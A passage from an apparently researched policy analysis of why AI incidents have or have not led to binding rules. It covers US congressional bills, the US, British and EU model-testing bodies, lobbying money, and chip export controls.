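The proposals have nonetheless become stricter. Politico reported, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' November roundup, that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte. Her new version would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. It would also require companies to report more incidents, and would require audits and disclosures when they use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to examine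 the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress how to respond.

The caucus resembles an office the NRC set up after Three Mile Island to study operating data, but the caucus has no inspectors and can't require companies to hand over their records. The proposal for more incident reporting would help with that. If the new Congress passes the proposal, the intrusions will have contributed to a binding law on advanced AI.

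### The bodies that test models

Rules on advanced AI also need people who can tell whether a model is dangerous. The American, British and European bodies that do this work have different strengths.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but it can't compel a company to take part. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. The June draft bill from Obernolte and Trahan would establish the center in law and give it $300 million over three years, which is about ten times the 2024 maximum each year. The bill hasn't passed, and the draft predates the July intrusions.

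Britain's AI Security Institute has much more money. In 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It too depends on companies' consent, because the government has not passed the bill meant to give it a firmer legal basis. The government set up the institute's forerunner in 2023 because it was concerned about the most capable models, not because of a scandal over existing ones.

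The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from companies that make general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. In 2025 the office had about 125 staff, who also work on research, innovation and the rest of the AI Act. The simplification law moved more enforcement from national regulators to the office.

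There is no clear case of legislators cutting these bodies' funding because AI scandals had made people distrust them, which would have supported the erosion view. The American and British governments removed the word "safety" from their bodies' names in 2025, and British ministers narrowed their institute's work to security risks, but these changes followed a political shift towards economic growth and national security. There is also no clear case of the bodies' budgets rising sharply after a scandal, which would have supported the demand view. Britain set up its institute before the scandals described here, and the EU had written the AI Office's powers into law by 2024.

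The missing regulators in Austria, Belgium and Croatia show that governments can lack the capacity to regulate even when the public is demanding action. Distrust could explain the delay, but so could slow national legislation or a shortage of specialists. The delay affects advanced AI less than it affects nudifying apps, because the AI Office supervises the most capable models directly.

### Other explanations

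The president's opposition is probably the main reason the intrusions had not led to a binding federal law. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, too, prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Republican senators have less reason to negotiate over a bill that their own president would probably veto. But his opposition can't explain everything, because Congress passed no general AI safety law under President Biden either, and Britain's bill has stalled even though Britain has no such president.

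Lobbying is another possible explanation. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that the interest group Leading the Future had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz. It spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, in a congressional primary in June. Other legislators may have concluded that regulating AI puts their careers at risk.

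Money alone doesn't explain Bores's defeat, since Public First spent $15 million to support him. The attack also hurt the attackers. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman backed out of a second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Lobbyists still have an easier task than their opponents, because they only need to stop a bill at one of the several stages it has to pass.

Some companies want regulation, so measures that the industry had asked for could look like the result of public anger. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that a group in the Public First network had raised. OpenAI's call for national rules is harder to interpret, because its president was funding the other side. A company might sincerely want rules after an intrusion and also prefer one federal law to many state ones. The accord includes commitments that some companies had already made, so it may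 have needed little public pressure.

Competition with China has been a reason both to oppose AI rules and to tighten them. The administration justified its order against state laws partly by the need to keep ahead of China. But in November a scandal over Nvidia and China's access to its chips led members of both parties to seek tighter export controls. On 16 November the Commerce Department acted against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. Chips are among the few things a government can count and control to limit who trains advanced AI. So a scandal about espionage and trade has led to firmer action on access to computing power than the intrusions have, although the purpose was to keep ahead of China, not to make models safer.

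Distrust of government may also have contributed to the deadlock in Congress, though AI harms didn't necessarily cause that distrust. According to Saxena, the plan to override state laws drew more opposition than anything else in the House package. Trahan's office said the original bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, and the override would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. A Californian who wanted strict rules for advanced AI might accept that exchange if she trusted the federal government, but she would have good reason to refuse it if she expected the administration not to enforce the new rules. Her distrust would make a federal safety law harder to pass, but it would come from what the president has said about regulation, and she might feel it even if no AI system had ever hurt anyone.
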